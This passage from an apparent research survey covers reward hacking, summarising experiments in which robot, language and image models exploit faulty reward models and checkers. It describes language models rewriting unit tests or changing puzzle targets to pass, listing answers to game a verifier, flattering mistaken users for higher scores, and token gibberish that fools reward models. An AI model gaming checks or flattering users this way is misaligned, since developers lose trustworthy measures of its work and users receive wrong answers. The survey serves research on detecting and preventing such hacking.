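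Jeung and colleagues count a *score crossing* when the same video gets a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. For several models, crossings were most common when a paraphrase described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. With these paraphrases, scores crossed on 61% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% for the two RoboReward models.

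These figures are high partly because even one disagreement among about nine wordings counts. For GPT-5.1, only 10% of individual paraphrases reversed the judgement made with the original instruction. The RoboReward models had an advantage because they were trained on videos from the same collections, though with different task descriptions.

A policy can't exploit the wording of an instruction that stays fixed during training. But the wording affects which failures earn a high score, so a developer could see hacking with one phrasing and not with another. The effect also matters when a system simply picks the highest-scoring of several attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with more score crossings picked worse attempts.

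Gumbsch and colleagues use this sensitivity to repair a reward. A second vision-language model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and they keep a new version if it improves the reward model's verdicts on a few demonstrations. They rate each version by

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

Gumbsch and colleagues cut each demonstration into clips that end at different moments, and count every clip that ends before the task is complete as a failure. For a robot moving a can, the original instruction led the reward model to accept 26.1% of the failures and all of the successes, for a rating of 0.749. The best new instruction led it to accept none of the failures and 68.8% of the successes, for a rating of 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would have rated 1.000, so the search for instructions can easily end in a useless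 reward. The researchers run the search several times and keep the best result.

Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, the new instructions worked about as well as a hand-written success test. Some of the instructions matched the reward model's mistakes, such as one that described a blue stick as red because the model misidentified its color.

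The 0% false-positive rate comes from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so the rate may be higher on new attempts. The failures in those demonstrations are all unfinished versions of the right action. None shows a robot picking up the wrong can, so the search can't favour an instruction that makes the reward model reject that mistake.

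## Experiments on language models

A language model's output is text, so the scorer receives all of it, whereas a robot's reward model has to infer what happened from a few camera frames. The scorer can still rate the text's quality incorrectly. Developers mainly score open-ended answers with reward models trained on people's preferences, and code and mathematics with checkers such as unit tests and answer keys.

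### From pairs of answers to a score

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number. To fit the Bradley–Terry model for a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

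If both answers score the same, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people would choose the answer they did, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Human preference data record which answer people chose, but not why. If people often choose longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model can predict many of those choices from length alone.

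### Measuring overoptimisation

By 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimisation in language models but had rarely measured it carefully, because human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

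They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the policy's ordinary answers is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

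$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement diminishes. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gold score falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

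Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were in. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with reward model size, so the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

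In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence doesn't measure the amount of optimisation consistently across the two methods.

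Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors in the proxies can't explain the decline in gold score. If the gold score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the errors, each extra point of proxy score still raises the gold score by half a point on average.

The main weakness of the design is that it measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, the gold model, rather than from people's judgments. If the gold model overrates long answers, needless length counts as real quality in the experiment.

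### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the independent measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The problem persists without a separate reward model, which suggests that the limited preference data are part of the cause.

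*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It combines the amount of data and the amount of optimisation in one rule. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence limit of $K$, performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Letting the policy move further helps while $K$ is smaller than $\log M$. Once $\log M$ is smaller, further movement gains nothing, and only more comparisons raise the ceiling. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It describes a plateau, whereas Gao's formulas also describe the fall after the peak, so a developer can use the rule to decide when to stop but not to estimate how much damage continuing would do.

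### Longer answers

Length is one of the best-known features that policies exploit. Wang and colleagues call such features "survivor features" because they survive when a reward compresses many qualities into one number.

The 2024 study of direct methods tested a correction that deducts reward for length. The correction changed how the win rate against human-written answers varied with KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy may have turned to other features overrated in the preference data. Smaller models and models with tighter KL limits relied more on length, which is consistent with the idea that length is an easy feature to learn first.

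The independent measure is a problem here as well. If GPT-4 also prefers long answers, its judgements will understate the harm from padding.

### Agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to flattering answers, and whether this tendency predicts the effects of optimisation. They turned factual questions into prompts in which the user is mistaken. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

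The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model. These rates measure how often the reward wrongly favors agreement, not how often the model flatters users, because the researchers had told the model which answers to write.

The second test used best-of-n sampling, for which the reweighting is exact. If an answer scores at least as high as a fraction $U$ of the policy's answers, best-of-n multiplies its probability by about $nU^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely and one at the median becomes 2,048 times less likely, so the result depends almost entirely on which answers score highest.

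As predicted, flattery increased with $n$ on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and decreased on the others. The researchers had measured the averages on answers from a different model, so the prediction wasn't simply a restatement of the result.

They also found that, across the full set of prompts, a model flattered more after PPO training than before it. The 30% to 40% figure alone wouldn't predict this, since correction scored higher on most prompts. Flattery may have increased more on some prompts than it decreased on others, or the PPO reward may have had different errors from the public reward models.

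Even if raters usually prefer flattery, flattering answers may not score higher on average. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to nine of ten correct answers 60% of the time, but the tenth is so good that they prefer it to the flattering one 99% of the time. In log-odds, the flattering answer gains 0.41 from each of the nine comparisons, about 3.7 in total, and loses 4.6 on the tenth, so it scores slightly below the average correct answer. A few excellent corrections in the preference data can therefore offset a widespread mild bias toward flattery.

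Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this. If it's true, having someone else label the answers would be a simple improvement.

### Gibberish with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for high-scoring text that no reader would accept, unlike long or flattering answers, which are at least readable. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. The researchers had a model answer ordinary prompts, then replaced every token with another according to a fixed mapping, which turned the answers into nonsense. A reward model scored the nonsense, and the researchers used the scores to train the first model with GRPO.

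One mapping shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other kept each token's number but looked it up in a different model's vocabulary. The tests used 100 prompts with eight outputs each, on two reward models from the Skywork family:

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
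| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Trained, other vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The random tokens are an important control because they show that the reward models don't give nonsense high scores in general, so the training must have found particular patterns that raise the score. With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based reward model gave an average score of −18.2 before training. After training, it scored a string of programming terms and multilingual fragments higher than GPT-5's five-sentence story about a girl and her dog.

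This reward model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. As with Robometer and the drawers, it was accurate on ordinary examples but made large errors elsewhere.

It's much less clear that normal training would find these errors. The researchers switched off the KL penalty and used a mapping that made every output nonsense from the start. An ordinary policy starts with readable text and would almost never produce such strings by chance. I therefore treat the attack as evidence about reward models, and the length and flattery results as better evidence about how training changes policies. A developer would also notice gibberish immediately but might miss slightly longer or more agreeable answers.

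### What more preference data buys

Researchers have directly tested collecting more comparisons as a remedy. In Gao's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. Zhang and colleagues cite Gao's paper as showing that more data worsens overoptimisation, which is the opposite of its result.

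The benefit requires much more labelling. If the 2026 scaling rule holds exactly, a tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on performance by about 12%, and another tenfold increase to a million raises it by another 10%. More comparisons also can't correct a bias that the raters share, because the reward model learns that bias more accurately.

### Why an objective rule still leaves gaps

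*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the preference model with a checker, but a checker's rule is objective only about what it checks.

Tests cover a limited number of cases. The programming exercises in MBPP have about three tests each, while an extended version has about 105. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed output as proof that the code works, so a program could pass by printing the expected result without computing it. A coding agent may also be able to edit its own tests. Grading against an answer key checks the final answer but not the reasoning.

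Some checkers measure only the part of a request that is easy to check. If a user wants a helpful letter that mentions a date twice, a program can count the dates but can't assess whether the letter is helpful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier researchers added a preference model or a language model judge to assess the rest. This takes extra memory and computation during training, and it reintroduces the errors of a learned scorer.

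### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that let them measure hacking exactly. The model gets several numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

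The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight open models. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the puzzle.

They then added a common earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate examples from a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. Roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter let those attempts through because it was based on the proxy reward.

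The models almost never hacked after the imitation stage, but several began to within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same contaminated examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data. Higher shares made hacking start sooner. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking with every share, whereas Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the lowest share and 45% to 52% with the others.

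The examples also affected how models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without those examples, changed the puzzle. When it failed to reach a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to match.

Khalifa and colleagues chose a task with an obvious loophole, so these rates don't estimate how often coding models hack in general. They also tested whether the hacking carried over to other programming tasks.

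### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A policy can hack a checker without editing anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

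The researchers' second checker renames the trains and cars before testing the answer, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names doesn't. They trained two copies of the open model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker.

When training used the original checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing, while the reward from the renamed version levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The model trained with renaming showed almost no gap.

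Because the copies differed only in their reward, this is good evidence that the weak checker caused the hacking, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Renaming adds little computation, since the checker just runs again on a relabelled problem. But it works only where changing names leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it wouldn't help with a history question.

### Gradual drift and sudden exploits

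Hacking a preference score usually changes a model's style gradually. A slightly longer or more agreeable answer can earn a slightly higher score, so training can move in that direction in small steps. The gold score then follows a smooth curve, which is why Gao and colleagues could predict it well beyond their original data.

A test exploit usually either works or fails. A half-rewritten test gets no reward, so the policy learns nothing about the exploit until an attempt completes it. The first success can then have a large effect, because if one attempt out of eight passes and the rest fail, GRPO gives it a relative reward of about +2.6. This makes the hack more likely, so it appears in more groups and its rate can climb quickly.

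This also explains why a few bad examples matter so much. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, a group of eight attempts contains at least one hack 0.8% of the time. If bad examples raise the chance per attempt to 1%, that figure rises to 7.7%, so training has nearly ten times as many opportunities to reinforce the hack.

Rewritten tests and drift in style need different checks. A developer can find a rewritten test by comparing files before and after an attempt, and one example is enough to prove that it happened. Because one long answer isn't evidence of a drift in style, the developer has to compare many answers from different stages of training, using people or a judge that doesn't favor the same styles as the reward model.

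How gradually hacking develops depends on whether a partial exploit earns partial reward, not on whether the scorer is a network or a program. The hand-written score in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-rule experiment produced gradual padding without a preference model. A checker that gives reward in proportion to the fraction of tests passed could also produce gradual hacking.

### When a faulty checker does little harm

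In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied ordinary gaps in tests, without giving the model a file to edit. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the much larger set of extra tests. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points but did almost no measurable harm. On new tasks, the model trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the study ruled out a difference above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Wrong programs that passed the tests were about as common at the end of training as at the start, and training for twice as long didn't make them more common.

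Because of these gaps, some wrong programs were rewarded. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, about 48% were definitely wrong. The model already made these mistakes before training, and training didn't make them more frequent. This doesn't rule out an increase in larger models or much longer runs.

The reweighting formula can't fully explain why hacking took over in *Countdown-Code* but not here. Under that formula, if two answers to the same prompt earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If a model solves a puzzle honestly 50 times as often as it rewrites the test, the ratio should stay at 50 to 1, because both earn a reward of 1. Hacks should take over only on puzzles that the model can hardly solve, but some models in *Countdown-Code* stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve.

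Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest an explanation for why language models learn exploits that work across many prompts. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt can make it more likely on others. Training on every prompt therefore reinforces an exploit that works everywhere, whereas an exploit that works on only one prompt becomes less likely as the model trains on the prompts where it fails.

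In one experiment, a tiny network learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in one condition and the same for all 64 in the other. The checker made the same number of errors in both conditions.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. Training reduced this to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed across problems. When every problem had the same wrong answer, the error rate after training was 16% on average, but the ten runs varied too much for this to be a clear increase. With a learning rate three times as high, the error rate for the shared wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

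Rewriting a test works on every Countdown puzzle, but passing three weak MBPP tests with a wrong program usually takes a different program for each task. The explanation therefore fits both results. It remains a hypothesis for full-sized models, because the network had only about 100,000 parameters and very high learning rates could increase even the narrow errors.

Li and colleagues compared two checker repairs that removed the same number of errors and found differences of up to 38 points in final accuracy. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to judge a checker. The result suggests that developers should look first for wrong answers that pass on many prompts and that the model already tends to give.

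### Removing the bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that had hacked more than 96% of the time. Removing every hack from the imitation examples before training worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy.

This filter needs a reliable test of correctness, but the test only has to be run once, on a fixed set of examples. For Countdown, that means evaluating about 16,000 arithmetic expressions, which takes almost no computation. For ordinary software, it could mean writing better tests for every task or paying people to review the code. The filter also can't stop a model from discovering a hack by itself, as two of the eight models did without any imitation stage.

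The researchers tried other remedies during reinforcement learning. Telling the model not to modify the tests brought hacking below 20%, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward when the model hacked also brought the rate below 20%, and the true reward recovered. This penalty requires detecting tampering on every attempt, which a simple file comparison can do in Countdown.

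Even the largest deduction leaves a hack with a reward of 0.25, compared with zero for an honest failure. If one attempt in a group hacks and the other seven fail, GRPO's scaling still gives the hack a relative reward of +2.6, the same as without the deduction. The deduction therefore discourages hacking mainly on puzzles where some attempts succeed honestly. Deducting the full reward would remove the hack's advantage over an honest failure.

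File comparison can't catch a wrong program that passes weak tests, because the program hasn't tampered with anything. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, in its setting, even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The correction it proposes relies on a sample of the model's answers that someone has checked for correctness by another method.

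## Experiments on image generators

An image generator can raise its score only by changing the picture, because it has no test file to rewrite. The scorer is usually a neural network, because nobody has a formula for whether a picture looks good.

### Training a generator against a score

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by removing noise in steps, the same way the drawer robot's policy produced arm movements. An *autoregressive* image model produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. Developers first train either kind on captioned pictures, then train it further to increase a score.

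One method passes gradients through the scorer. Because the scorer is a network, a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, trace that effect back through the denoising steps, and adjust the generator's parameters directly. DRaFT (2023) works this way. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by going back through only the last two steps.

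The other method is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. DDPO, also from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the finished picture. Several newer methods use GRPO on groups of pictures made from the same prompt.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier suggestion that gradient methods are more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning. This is plausible because a gradient can point towards any pixel change that raises the score, including faint patterns that the generator would almost never produce by chance, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce pictures that the generator has already made. The experiments below differ in their generators, rewards and learning rates, so they can't settle the question.

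### What each reward does to the pictures

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model, for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

- HPS, a preference score from a network trained on people's choices between pictures
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
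- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The researchers tracked eight scores during training, including the ones used as rewards. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the detector and prompt-matching scores. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the detector and prompt-matching scores but lowered the other two. Three broader scores did not improve consistently under any reward. The HPS run deteriorated so badly after about 1,200 steps that the researchers plotted only the earlier steps.

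The pictures changed in ways that matched the rewards. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Training on the detector or ORM produced bare scenes with the requested object in the middle, where it is presumably easy to recognise. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

Distorted structure appeared with every reward. The generators drew bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

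Ba and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, using gradients instead of reinforcement learning. Their reward was CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half the CLIP gain (3.4%), with both preference scores down by less than 0.1%.

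They blame hacking partly on prompts having different maximum scores. A picture of a plain grey stone may never score as highly as one of a sunset, but ordinary training pushes both towards the same target. Their loss is a constant target minus the reward, and a constant has no effect on the gradient, so the target's value can't be the cause. The more likely problem is that training keeps pushing a prompt's score up after it has reached the best that a good picture can get. To prevent this, they give each prompt its own targets, taken from the best of 50 pictures that the generator made before training.

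### Flaws that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the scorers could recognise distorted structure. People labelled pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one with visible artefacts and one without. A scorer got 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher and 0.5 for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Flawed picture higher | Tie |
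|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

HPS and the detector have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS always scored one picture higher than the other, but was right only slightly more often than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of 202 pairs, probably because a chair with a missing leg is still recognisable as a chair. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. Training on the detector therefore does little to discourage artefacts, while HPS scores are almost unrelated to them.

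ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrote the question repeatedly, using examples that the model had got wrong, and kept the best versions. The final question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic effects. The procedure used about 200 labelled pictures of the same kind as those in the test, which gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scorers.

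The researchers added ArtifactReward to the existing rewards and had GPT-4o rate the resulting pictures. The table gives its scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
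| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

With HPS as the main reward, adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.12 and 0.19 and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.06 and 0.07. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o, like HPS, gives higher scores to strong colours, some of that loss may not matter to people. The aesthetic score did not fall when the detector was the main reward.

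The same table only partly supports the paper's claim that reward hacking is pervasive. GPT-4o rated every trained version of the 1B model, including those trained with faulty rewards, above the untrained one for realism, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. The 7B model is a clearer case of hacking, because HPS training lowered both realism and agreement with the prompt.

ArtifactReward can also be exploited. It scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training against it could favour artefacts it fails to detect.

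### How a hundredth of a point becomes a full-size reward

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using a version of HPS as the scorer. The score kept rising, but the pictures became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark instead. The generator and training method were the same, so the difference probably came from the scorer.

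Their explanation concerns the way GRPO normalises scores. Suppose a scorer gives four pictures 0.70 and another four 0.71. The mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the relative reward, or *advantage*, of each better picture is

$$\frac{0.71 - 0.705}{0.005} = +1$$

and that of each worse one is −1. If the scores had been 0.20 and 0.90, the advantages would have been exactly the same. Eight identical scores would have given no update at all, but a difference of one hundredth gives a full-size one.

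Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*. Pictures made from the same prompt often get very similar scores, so dividing by the scores' small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. The HPS scores were closer together than the UnifiedReward scores, and the HPS run collapsed sooner. This fits the explanation, although two scorers are not much evidence.

Normalisation gives prompts whose pictures score almost the same as much weight as prompts whose pictures score very differently, without changing which picture in a group scores highest. Random differences in score would mostly cancel out over many groups, but if the tiny differences come from a consistent bias towards stronger colour, every group pushes the generator in that direction. Normalisation therefore amplifies a bias that the scorer already has, and an unbiased scorer would be much less vulnerable.

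### Ranking pictures instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares every pair of pictures in a group of $G$, and the reward for picture $i$ is its *win rate*:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of other pictures that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer magnifies trivial differences. This argument is incomplete, because if the judge ranks eight nearly identical pictures consistently, their win rates still range from 0 to 1, and the best one gets an advantage of about +1.5 however small its lead.

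Ranking limits how much a generator gains from finding an outlier, a picture that the scorer greatly overrates. Suppose seven pictures score between 0.700 and 0.706 and an over-saturated one scores 0.76. With ordinary scores, the over-saturated picture's advantage is about +2.6. With win rates, it is +1.5, the same as for the top picture in any group of eight without ties.

The researchers also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the new judge. In the results below, "prompt details" is the percentage of requested details that Gemini 2.5 Pro found in the pictures for 600 test prompts. The last three columns show scores from scorers that the researchers didn't use in training.

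| Training reward | Prompt details (%) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Converting the same scorer's scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift toward darkness in the example pictures, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters as well as the scorer. But on prompt details, the conversion added only 0.70 of the 5.84 points separating *Pref-GRPO* from ordinary UnifiedReward training, and most of the improvement came with the new judge.

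Comparing every pair increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16. The method also tolerates random mistakes. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the prompt-detail score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. They didn't run a similar test with a consistent bias, which ranking can't remove. For example, if a judge always picks the darker of two pictures, the darkest picture in each group gets a win rate of 1.

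### Repeated pictures, still videos and extra faces

A generator can also lose variety and make much the same picture every time. The usual scorers rate one picture at a time, so their scores can't reflect this loss. Under the reweighting formula, a sufficiently weak KL penalty leaves only the highest-scoring pictures for each prompt, even if the scorer rates each picture correctly.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes repetitive structures and lost variety to methods that apply one final reward to every denoising step, although different steps do different work. Applying the reward this way may make the problem worse, but the formula predicts a loss of variety however the training distributes the reward. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards for exploration at intermediate steps and describes reward hacking in diffusion models as still unresolved.

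A video generator can earn a high reward by producing clips with little motion. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator by passing gradients through a fixed reward model. This model scored the generator's compressed internal representation, which takes less computation than producing and scoring the finished frames. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while automatic measures of motion and image quality fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and from 67.91 to 64.23, respectively. A measure of whether the subject looks the same throughout the clip rose slightly. A motionless subject scores well on that measure, so an average of several quality scores could partly hide the failure.

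That run included a term that kept the generator close to real video. Without it, the clips began to blur at around step 15, developed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues counter reward hacking by continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips, updating it ten times for each update of the generator. The reward model learns to rank good real clips above both generated clips and poor real ones. Retraining alone was not enough. In one version, the motion score fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 16.67 at step 450. The full method also stops training the generator to raise a clip's score once it reaches that of a matching real clip, and it moves the generator's internal features closer to those of real clips. Its motion score was 86.72 at step 600.

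The survey by Wang and colleagues gives an example of another kind of failure, in which three-dimensional objects have several front faces. A head with a face on every side looks right in each flat view that the reward model scores, but nobody would accept the whole object. The simulated claw fooled its human judge in a similar way.

### Whether a verifiable reward would help

Hong and colleagues write that rewards for images are often "non-verifiable imperfect proxies of human preferences", whereas a program can often check whether a text answer is correct. Their own results give reason to doubt the implication that more objective rewards would reduce hacking. Training on the detector still produced bare scenes and distorted objects, even though whether a picture contains the requested cow is about as easy to check as anything in image generation.

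*Are we really tilting?* (2026) used a reward that measured how blue a picture was, which a computer can calculate exactly from the pixels. This avoids a complication with the detector, which is itself a trained network, so the policy might be exploiting its errors. The researchers used the blueness reward to steer a generator while it was making a picture, with no further training. Simple steering produced a flat blue image without the artist and the candles that the prompt had asked for. A gentler version made the picture very blue but kept both.

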